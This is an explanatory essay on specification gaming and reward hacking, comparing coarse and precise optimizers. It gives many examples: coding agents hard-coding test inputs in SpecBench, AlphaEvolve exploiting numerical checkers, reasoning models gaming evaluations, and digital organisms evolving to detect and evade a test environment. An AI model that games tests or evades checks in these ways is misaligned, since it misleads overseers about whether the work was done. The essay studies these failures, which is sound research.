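# Satisficing and precise optimizers: how the way a system searches affects specification gaming

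## Proxy goals, specification gaming and the ways an optimizer can be coarse

An optimizer is any procedure that searches through options for one with a high score. It might tune the weights of a neural network or breed robot designs in a simulation. The score its designer writes rarely matches what they want in every respect. Optimizers regularly find options that score well but aren't what the designer wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. The usual remedy is a better score. If the score stays flawed, does it matter how the optimizer searches? In particular, could a cruder optimizer, one that stops at a good enough option or passes over fragile tricks, end up closer to what its designer wanted than a precise one?

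In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finished stacks, because random movement almost never produces one. So the team added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1.00 for stacking it. One draft of the lifting reward measured the brick's position from the wrong point, which was its bottom face according to *Specification gaming* (2020), a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. The arm learned to collect the reward by flipping the brick over, which puts the bottom face on top, instead of stacking it.

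Popov and colleagues went on to train policies (rules for choosing actions) that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, so the bug did no lasting damage. They had added the extra rewards because the search could not reach the plain stacking reward unaided, even though that reward described the task accurately. When they started attempts at random points along a successful run, the arm learned from the plain reward. Designers often write a flawed score because the optimizer is too weak to learn from an accurate one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of surprising AI behaviour, describes the same problem in the dungeon game NetHack. Winning is so rare there that agents usually train on the game's score, and many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels killing monsters.

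### True reward, proxy reward and hackable pairs

The true reward is what the designer wants, and usually nobody has written it down in full. The proxy reward, or proxy, is the score the optimizer receives instead. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome, and an exploit is a particular behaviour that does so, such as flipping the brick. When the objective is a reward, specification gaming is commonly called "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use this term only for exploits learned during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to three causes: the proxy compresses a rich goal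 into a simple score, the optimizer optimizes that score strongly, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. Of these, only the strong optimization is part of the search itself.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy $\pi$ earns an average true reward $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and an average proxy reward $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ while $J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching between policies in the set can never raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

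Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but its true reward is 1 instead of 2. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, no switch from one set of rooms to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. This holds only if the robot never randomizes. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and does nothing else, gets 0.5 on both measures. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

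Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy just as the true reward does. A constant proxy is safe because it gives the optimizer nothing to optimize. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best score. For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since identified.

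Practically every proxy is therefore hackable, and what matters is which of the bad pairs a given search will encounter. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path a search takes, and they warn that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy undervalues doing so. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a hackable pair also doesn't establish whether the policy that training produces is harmful.

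Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This describes the end point of a perfect search, and neither definition covers a search that stops short. Skalse and colleagues suggest, however, that future work should weight bad pairs by the chance that an optimizer meets them, and they name limiting the optimization as one way to prevent hacking.

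### Four kinds of search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to them, scores the results and builds the next generation from the better scorers. It needs only the score, with no formula for how the score depends on the candidate. A population can also cover distant parts of the space at once, which is why people class the method as global search. (So is plain random search, which just tries candidates from all over.)

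Evolution strategies, or ES, belong to this family but behave more locally than the name suggests. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, each round makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise to the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies. The parameters $\theta$ then move towards the noise that scored well:

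$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise used to make copy $n$, $R_n$ is that copy's normalized score and $\alpha$ is the step size. A separate setting, $\sigma$, scales the noise before it is added to the copies. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies a round for models with billions of parameters.

Gradient descent works from a single candidate. It computes the slope of the score, or of an error, with respect to every parameter, takes a small step in the improving direction, and repeats. This is efficient even with billions of parameters. But the method uses only the slope at the current point, so a better solution beyond a flat or falling stretch doesn't affect its steps.

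Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In modern systems this adjustment is usually a gradient step on a neural network, so RL overlaps with gradient descent. But an RL algorithm estimates the gradient from the agent's own attempts, so a behaviour that the agent never tries receives no reward.

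Selecting among samples does not change the model's parameters. In the simplest form, best-of-n, a program draws n outputs from the model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's outputs before selection form the base distribution, and best-of-n can return only an output that appears in n draws from it. Coding agents use a more elaborate form of selection when they write many versions of a program and keep the one that passes the most tests.

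Dharna and colleagues conclude that RL and evolution routinely find similar exploits, which counts against ranking the families from more gaming to less. A simulated humanoid tasked with varying how much its feet touched the ground learned to glide along on its hips. An earlier evolutionary search had found a similar exploit, flipping a six-legged robot onto its back.

### The argument for a weaker optimizer

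Krakovna and colleagues put the case that search quality matters in a single sentence of their 2020 post. Even if a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good RL algorithm may find an intricate solution quite unlike the intended one. A poorer algorithm would miss it and finish closer to what the designer meant. The lesson they drew was about specifications, which become more important to get right as algorithms improve. They blamed gaming on the task description and not on the algorithm. Turned around, though, their observation becomes an argument for using the poorer algorithm, and it then needs three steps:

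1. Exploits earn more proxy reward than honest solutions do.
2. Exploits are harder to find than honest solutions.
3. A weaker optimizer therefore stops before it reaches an exploit, at an honest solution.

Each step can fail.

Some exploits outscore honest play. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on those points circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players. By contrast, if the faulty draft used the values in the published reward table, flipping the Lego brick earned only a quarter of the reward for stacking it as intended. In that case, a stronger search would have abandoned flipping for stacking.

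Sometimes an exploit can at best match an honest solution's score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, so an honest solution can get full marks on the visible tests and no exploit can score higher.

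How hard exploits are to find varies a great deal. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of language models before and after RL training for reasoning, and the training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. Some of the models without that training could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit anything, which is just what the argument predicts. (The study is a poor guide to how hard exploits usually are, because the team chose tasks where cheating takes little skill.)

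In other cases the opposite is true, and the exploit is easier than the intended task. An agent rewarded for new screen images in Pokémon stood near some animated water and flowers, which supplied novelty far more easily than walking to the next town. In StarCraft II, agents that were supposed to learn small-scale combat ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. In Wang and colleagues' theory, training pushes a policy into a proxy's blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models and found that most hacked more often as tasks got harder. That makes sense if a harder task leaves the exploit as the easier option.

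Even if the exploits score highly and are hard to find, a weak optimizer may still stop at a simple, dishonest solution. In SpecBench, nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but less capable models did much worse on the hidden ones. One submission, supposedly a compiler, was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between visible and hidden scores as a measure of reward hacking, but part of the weaker models' gap is probably poor workmanship, because an honest but clumsy programmer would also write features that work alone and break together.

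When agents in SpecBench searched for longer, the typical gap never vanished, and the worst cases (the 90th percentile) often grew. Search strategies did not rank consistently across agents. Codex had its largest gap when it always kept the version with the best visible score, but OpenCode did better on the hidden tests under that rule than under a branching tree search. A less capable model and a shorter search are both "weaker optimizers", but they seem to have opposite effects on the gap in SpecBench.

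### Four senses of "coarse"

The word "coarse" also has at least four meanings, which discussions often confuse. A toy example with 1,000 possible designs in a row can separate them. Ninety-nine adjacent designs do the job as intended and score 8 on the proxy. One design far from that block is an exploit and scores 10. The remaining 900 score 0. An exhaustive search for the highest score always picks the exploit.

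An optimizer can be coarse by having a low stopping threshold. A satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a set score, might look through the designs in random order and take the first that scores at least 8. The chance that this design is the exploit is 1 in 100.

Another form of coarseness is weak selection, where the method shifts probability only a little towards high scores. Researchers often measure this shift with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The best of 10 random designs is the exploit with probability $1 - 0.999^{10}$, about 1%. With 1,000 draws, allowing repeats, the probability is 63%. The drawback of drawing only 10 is that all of them score 0 about 35% of the time. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the base distribution, also selects weakly if the fraction is not too small.

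A method can also have limited reach, meaning that it can find only a small set of solutions in practice. A search that starts inside the honest block and moves only to neighbours that score at least as well will never reach the exploit, however long it runs and however greedy it is. Reach can grow without much warning. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that switched to cartwheels when its optimizer improved, and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

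Finally, a method can be insensitive to narrow peaks. For example, it can average each design's score with those of its two neighbours. The exploit's score then falls to about 3.3, because the designs on either side of it score 0, while the middle of the honest block stays at 8. This search can inspect all 1,000 designs and pick the one with the highest average without choosing the exploit.

Suppose instead that the ninety-nine designs are easy exploits and the lone high scorer is the honest solution, which is roughly how the Lego task was set up for the arm. The exhaustive search still finds the high scorer, but the other searches miss it at least 99% of the time, provided the local search starts among the exploits. Coarse searches favour solutions that are common, nearby or broad, and whether those are honest depends on the task.

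Evolution strategies (ES) are the clearest example of an optimizer that is coarse in one sense and precise in another. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, showed that ES maximizes the average score of its noisy copies rather than the score of any single point. They ran it on an artificial landscape where a path climbs steadily while getting narrower. With wide noise ($\sigma = 0.12$), ES stalled partway because too many copies fell off the sides. With less noise it got further, and an ordinary gradient method followed the whole path. The noise level therefore determines how narrow a peak the search can detect.

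Apart from its averaging over nearby parameters, ES need not be coarse. Lehman and colleagues used it on a standard task, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. After 100 rounds of 10,000 trials each, ES scored about 6,000, level with a genetic algorithm and an RL method called TRPO. Even in a search this long, it still blurred narrow peaks. Random changes to the finished network's parameters lowered its score far less than the same changes did for the other two methods. Qiu and colleagues give this averaging as the main reason they saw less reward hacking with ES than with RL. The walking results cannot confirm that explanation, because the task had no known flaw in its reward.

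The averaging can also cause failures by itself. On another of Lehman and colleagues' landscapes, a ring of high scores surrounds a hole where the score is zero. A user of ES would normally keep its centre as the solution, but with wide noise the centre settled in the hole because the copies scattered around it did well on average.

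## How evolutionary and other global search exploits a flawed objective

Evolutionary algorithms have a long record of specification gaming. For years researchers mostly shared the stories by word of mouth, until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Several show in some detail how a search reached an exploit and why a local method might have missed it.

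### Vary, score, select, repeat

An evolutionary algorithm randomly changes candidates, scores them and selects among them, repeating until the budget runs out or a candidate scores well enough. Many versions also combine parts of two parent candidates.

To evolve a walking robot, for example, a designer might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls. This score is the only information the search has about what the designer wants, so a controller that covers the same distance without walking is just as likely to be selected as a parent.

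A single exploit can take over a population quickly when selection is strong. Suppose that an exploit scores 10 and an honest design scores 8, as in the earlier toy example, and that a population of 1,000 contains one exploit and 999 honest designs. If the algorithm keeps the best 100 and makes ten copies of each, the next generation has 10 exploits, the second has 100, and the third has 1,000. If the algorithm instead selects more weakly, by drawing parents in proportion to their scores, the exploit has a 29% chance of disappearing in the first round. If its share grows at the average rate, it takes about 31 generations to reach half the population.

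These figures assume perfect copying. If random changes break the exploit in more than nine copies out of ten, it dwindles even when the algorithm makes ten copies of each survivor, unless the algorithm also keeps its best parents unchanged.

An exploit can also spread without being copied. GenProg is an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs by editing their code and testing the results. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although their code was plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files. With no correct output to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and to all its peers, which had inherited nothing from it. Selection could then no longer favor working programs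 over broken ones, because both scored the same.

### Exploits with no slope leading to them

An evolutionary algorithm only compares scores, so it doesn't matter whether the score rises smoothly towards a solution or jumps. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the controller adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Controllers scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. But force values too large for the simulator to store rolled over to zero, so a controller that braked with enormous force could register zero force and get a perfect score.

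At forces too small to cause the overflow, more force presumably meant more stress and a lower score. A search that started from a sensible controller and followed the slope of the score would then have moved away from large forces. A random change can land beyond the overflow in one step.

GenProg usually scores a program by the number of tests it passes. This score has no useful gradient, because most small edits to a program don't change it. A team at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

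William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom on the same point, an edge case that the model handled wrongly. Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short range. If the model also had them repel at distances slightly larger than those where it failed, a downhill search starting from separated atoms would have pushed them apart before it reached the flaw. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

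Like evolution, reinforcement learning doesn't need a formula for the reward, and it can also jump to an overflow. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that Krakovna maintains, includes an RL algorithm that set off an overflow error in a physics simulator while maximizing the forward speed of a simulated cheetah.

### Searches that can change the body

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, changing their bodies and neural controllers together. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that turned their height into speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

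Peter Krcah later evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some got high scores by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground instead. Under this measure, some creatures appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. They were shaped like a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

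Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a subtler version of this problem when they evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their undersides sank into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, which drove them along the ground. A search over controllers alone could not have found this exploit, because the time step depended on the body.

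This kind of exploit depends mainly on what the designer lets the search change. Krakovna's list also includes an RL agent that could modify its own body. It grew extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forwards, much like Sims's creatures.

Closing a loophole often worked. Sims's creatures eventually evolved many legitimate ways of moving, and GenProg repaired programs properly once its users had changed the tests or banned certain behaviour. Charles Ofria had more trouble with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for resources. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and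 the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop copying.

Ofria randomized the inputs. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed those tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster than its rivals in the real environment. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms ran. His test was only pass or fail, so organisms could not gain by scoring higher on it, but selection for fast copying outside the test still favored those that evaded it.

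### Simple exploits

Most of the evolutionary examples suggest that exploits are easier to find than honest solutions, whereas the argument for a weaker optimizer assumes they are harder. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler for evolution than achieving the intended result. A tall body that falls over needs no coordination between limbs, and returning an empty list takes less code than sorting one. Feldt expected his braking problem to need many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious.

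In another example, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were safe to eat. They happened to present food and poison in strict alternation. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, reversing whatever had happened last time. This strategy needed only a small network, and a weaker search would probably have found it too.

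Some exploits were less simple and seem harder to find by chance. Some of Sims's jumping creatures, for example, launched themselves by knocking two corners of their bodies together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the collision code. The collection may also exaggerate how common simple exploits are, because they are easier to notice and make better stories. They are still common enough that a designer can't rely on a short or clumsy search to stop at the intended solution.

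### The lens-design comparison

Giving two optimizers the same flawed objective would provide better evidence. A lens problem from 1990 comes close to that. The organizer of an international conference challenged designers to make the best lens they could from four pieces of a standard glass, with a focal length of 100 mm, a speed of f/3 and a field of 15 degrees. According to Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, a software vendor's page about the winning lens, the top five of 44 entries were essentially the same design, and experts suspected that nothing better existed.

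Lehman and colleagues report that an evolved lens system was twice as good as the two leading families of solutions, which they say came from a non-evolutionary optimizer. The evolved design met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Its designers, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, reported a smaller lead in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (2007). They gave a blur spot of 0.00167 mm for their design, 23% smaller than the 0.00218 mm of the best conference entry, and a length of 23 metres.

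This may partly be a case of global search finding an absurd solution that local search had missed. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* that most popular lens-design routines follow the slope and accept only improving steps, so they often get stuck at the best design near their starting point. But the 1990 entrants were human experts using such software, and they could reject a ridiculous lens on sight. Gagné and colleagues also combined their evolution strategies with a local search routine from lens-design software, so their search wasn't purely global.

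They also tried a second, closely related evolution strategy on the same problem. It produced a lens with a blur spot of 0.00393 mm, which would have ranked around the middle of the 1990 field. Only the first strategy produced the 23-metre lens, so it is hard to blame the result on evolutionary search in general.

In the team's other problem, a client needed an imaging lens. A human expert spent about 40 hours designing one and stopped when it met the specification with a small margin. Without manufacturing errors, the evolved lens made a spot about half the size of the expert's. Thibault and colleagues then simulated 20 manufactured copies of each design, with small random errors in the glass, the thicknesses and the alignment.

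| Result | Expert's lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the spot after manufacturing errors | 300% | 850% |
| Spot size that half the copies would stay under | 25 µm | 34 µm |
| Spot size that 90% of copies would stay under | 32 µm | 63 µm |

The evolved lens scored better than the expert's design on the proxy but would have performed worse once manufactured. The score did not account for manufacturing errors, whereas an experienced designer tends to discard shapes that are hard to build. The expert also stopped searching much earlier. It is unclear from this study whether the expert's design held up because the search was less thorough or because the expert knew more about the true reward. Thibault and colleagues proposed adding manufacturing tolerances to the score.

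### What catalogues can show

A single documented case is enough to prove that an exploit is possible, and a good one also shows how it worked, but it can't show how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues appealed for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of these are surprising but legitimate solutions rather than exploits. One digital organism, for example, evolved a step counter to stop exactly at the end of a trail. The collection doesn't include the runs in which nothing odd happened, and Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to find out how common surprises are.

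Krakovna's list has the same limitation. Krakovna and colleagues said it had around 60 examples in April 2020. A copy from April 2024 has 62, none from a source dated after 2021. Roughly 25 of these involve evolutionary algorithms and 30 involve reinforcement learning. The other seven include a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

These totals don't show that evolution and RL game their objectives about equally often. Fourteen of the 25 evolutionary entries are credited to Lehman and colleagues, so more than half come from one appeal for stories. The list also barely grew between 2020 and 2024, while researchers kept reporting exploits elsewhere, because its size depends on how much effort people put into adding to it.

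Even a complete list of exploits could give the wrong impression of which method games its objective more often. Suppose one method games the objective in 1% of 10,000 runs, and another does so in half of 100 runs. The list would have 100 cases of the first method and 50 of the second, although the second is 50 times as likely to game the objective in any given run. A fair comparison requires the number of runs as well as the number of exploits, and ideally the same tasks for both methods.

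### Language models that write the candidates

In newer evolutionary systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model makes the changes. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and asks the model for altered versions of some of the better ones. A separate program, usually written by the user, runs and scores each version, and the high scorers become parents for the next round. Random edits mostly break code, but a language model's edits usually make sense and can draw on the user's advice, so a run needs only thousands of samples from the model rather than millions.

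Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For many of these, it evolved programs that were themselves search routines. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and might try millions. The language model searches for good search methods, which then do the fast, exhaustive work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system improved on the best known result for 23 problems and equalled it for 36.

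An evolutionary search can exploit a flawed objective even when a language model proposes the code, although the model's tendency to write code as people do might be expected to keep the search closer to sensible solutions. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve took advantage of gaps in the scoring programs. Some programs checked a condition at a limited number of points when it should have held everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests only multiples of 0.1. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at all of those points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Other gaps came from scoring programs that relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

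Their very first problem went wrong in this way. It asks how large the following ratio can be for a function $f$:

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\, f(x+t)\, dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\, dx\right)^2}$$

The numerator is the function's smallest overlap with a copy of itself shifted by between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, it eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the numerical method and received an impossibly high score. The proved limit makes this kind of exploit easy to catch, but few designers outside mathematics have such a limit.

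If they tried the problem again, they would keep the powerful search but let it propose only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. A program can integrate those exactly, so there is no numerical error to exploit. In the toy example's terms, this limits the search's reach without lowering its stopping threshold or weakening its selection. The same restriction had worked well on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve beat every previous bound it targeted.

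One of those results also shows the risk of judging solutions by how odd they look. For a different question about overlapping functions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from about 0.902 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. Georgiev and colleagues call this function highly irregular, as they did the exploits, so a search that avoided irregular functions would have missed the record too. They think the irregularity is part of why traditional methods struggle with the problem.

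More accurate checks take longer, and an evolutionary search needs a great many of them. For another problem, the team compared a fast scoring program that made rounding errors with a slower one that used exact fractions. This trade-off between speed and accuracy is easier to avoid when the solution is a finite object that a program can check completely. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to three problems of roughly this kind. In that work, the mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics, because the objective is flawed if the program checks the wrong property, even when the check is exact.

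## How gradient descent and reinforcement learning exploit a flawed reward

Gradient descent can exploit a flawed score more directly than evolution can when the scorer is differentiable, meaning the score changes smoothly as the candidate changes. It follows the slope of the score, which leads towards the scorer's errors as readily as towards better solutions. When a scorer has no usable slope, reinforcement learning can still train on its scores, but the agent has to try an exploit before training can reinforce it.

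### Following the slope of an error

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward learned from people's preferences as a blend of two parts:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable an output really is, $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, such as a confident tone, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the learned reward matches the true one. With $\alpha = 0.8$, an answer with $q = 0.8$ and $s = 0$ scores 0.64, while a worse but more confident answer with $q = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.68.

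The slope of $r$ blends the slopes of $q$ and $s$ in the same proportions. At a smooth peak of $q$, the slope of $q$ is zero, so any remaining slope comes from $s$. Gradient descent that starts from the best possible output will therefore usually move away from it, even if $\alpha$ is 0.99, though the move may be tiny if true quality falls off steeply in that direction.

Small errors can add up when an output has many parts. Suppose a program rates images of 10,000 pixels, and its error adds or subtracts 0.01 points for each unit of brightness in each pixel. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the score. Changing every pixel by just 0.01 units in that direction raises the score by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$ point. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples, and to a person the altered image can look the same as the original.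 Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01 points, so a search that tried them would gain almost nothing from this error.

Text is different because a language model chooses whole words, with no small steps between them, so the reward model's gradient doesn't pass directly back to the language model's parameters. Developers usually train with RL instead, which uses only the reward model's scores. The reward model's errors still matter, since true quality tends to rise and then fall as this training continues.

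### Slow to discover, fast to amplify

The basic update in many RL algorithms follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

$J$ is the average reward, $y$ is an attempt sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $R(y)$ is the reward for that attempt. The only gradient on the right-hand side is that of the policy's probabilities, and the reward is a number that multiplies it. The update therefore makes well-rewarded attempts more likely and contains no information about attempts the policy didn't make.

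Suppose that a policy stumbles on an exploit once in every 1,000 attempts, and that each round of training uses 64 attempts, or rollouts. The chance that a round includes the exploit is $1 - 0.999^{64}$, about 6%, so it takes 16 rounds on average to turn up. Suppose that every update from then on multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The odds start at 1 to 999, so they become even after $\ln(999)/0.5 \approx 14$ updates. Rarer exploits take much longer to appear but only slightly longer to spread:

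| Starting probability | Chance of appearing in 64 rollouts | Average rounds until it appears | Updates from there to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 16 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 157 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | about 15,600 | 28 |

Reinforcement learning can take a long time to discover a rare exploit, because the average wait before first sampling it is inversely proportional to its probability. Once the exploit is found, amplifying it is fast, since the number of updates needed to make it common grows only logarithmically as its initial probability shrinks.

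The example overstates how quickly the exploit becomes likely, because a round that doesn't include the exploit can't reinforce it. If only the rounds that include it multiply its odds, the 1-in-1,000 exploit takes about 39 rounds to reach a probability of 1.2%, then another 10 or so to reach 50%. Its probability could also fall in the early rounds, while updates reinforce other behaviour. Someone watching the average reward would see almost no sign of the exploit for most of the run, before it suddenly took over. A run that stopped at round 30 would probably have avoided the exploit.

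Some algorithms also give rare successes more weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train language models, takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average for a group of rollouts on the same task, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in 64 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the one success gets a weight of 7.9 in the update. If half of them succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.

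This arithmetic is the same whether the rare behaviour is honest or an exploit. If the exploit is common and the honest solution is rare, the process entrenches the exploit.

### Larger networks, finer actions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the main early experiment on how an RL agent's capability affects gaming. They kept each flawed reward fixed and varied the agent. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments, which covered road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or took measurements in only part of the road network.

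Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, which they call a phase transition.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled with little disruption, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and a twentieth is waiting to join. If letting it in slows all the cars to 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays on the ramp and the others continue at 20, the average is 19, even though the stopped car never arrives.

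Pan and colleagues also varied three other capabilities, each in a single environment:

- **Length of training.** In Riverraid, the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell.
- **Quality of observations.** In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the agent better information. The proxy reward barely changed and the true reward fell slightly.
- **Resolution of actions.** In the traffic simulation, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step size. With a step of 0.5, for example, a choice of 0.3 becomes 0.5. As they made the steps finer, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

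The rounding test is the most literal comparison of a coarse optimizer with a precise one. The coarse optimizer behaved better for the designer, though the test covered only one traffic task and one network size. The result doesn't quite fit the usual argument that a precise search finds an exploit with a higher score, because finer control led to worse behaviour for the designer without improving the agent's score on its own objective.

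Some of the other failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because restrictions are politically unpopular when infections aren't visible. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, but the true reward was the patient's expected bill. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin lowers the bill only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. Many patients would accept a higher bill for the lower risk.

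Larger networks did no harm under the other four proxies. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks usually steered better, so they survived longer and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

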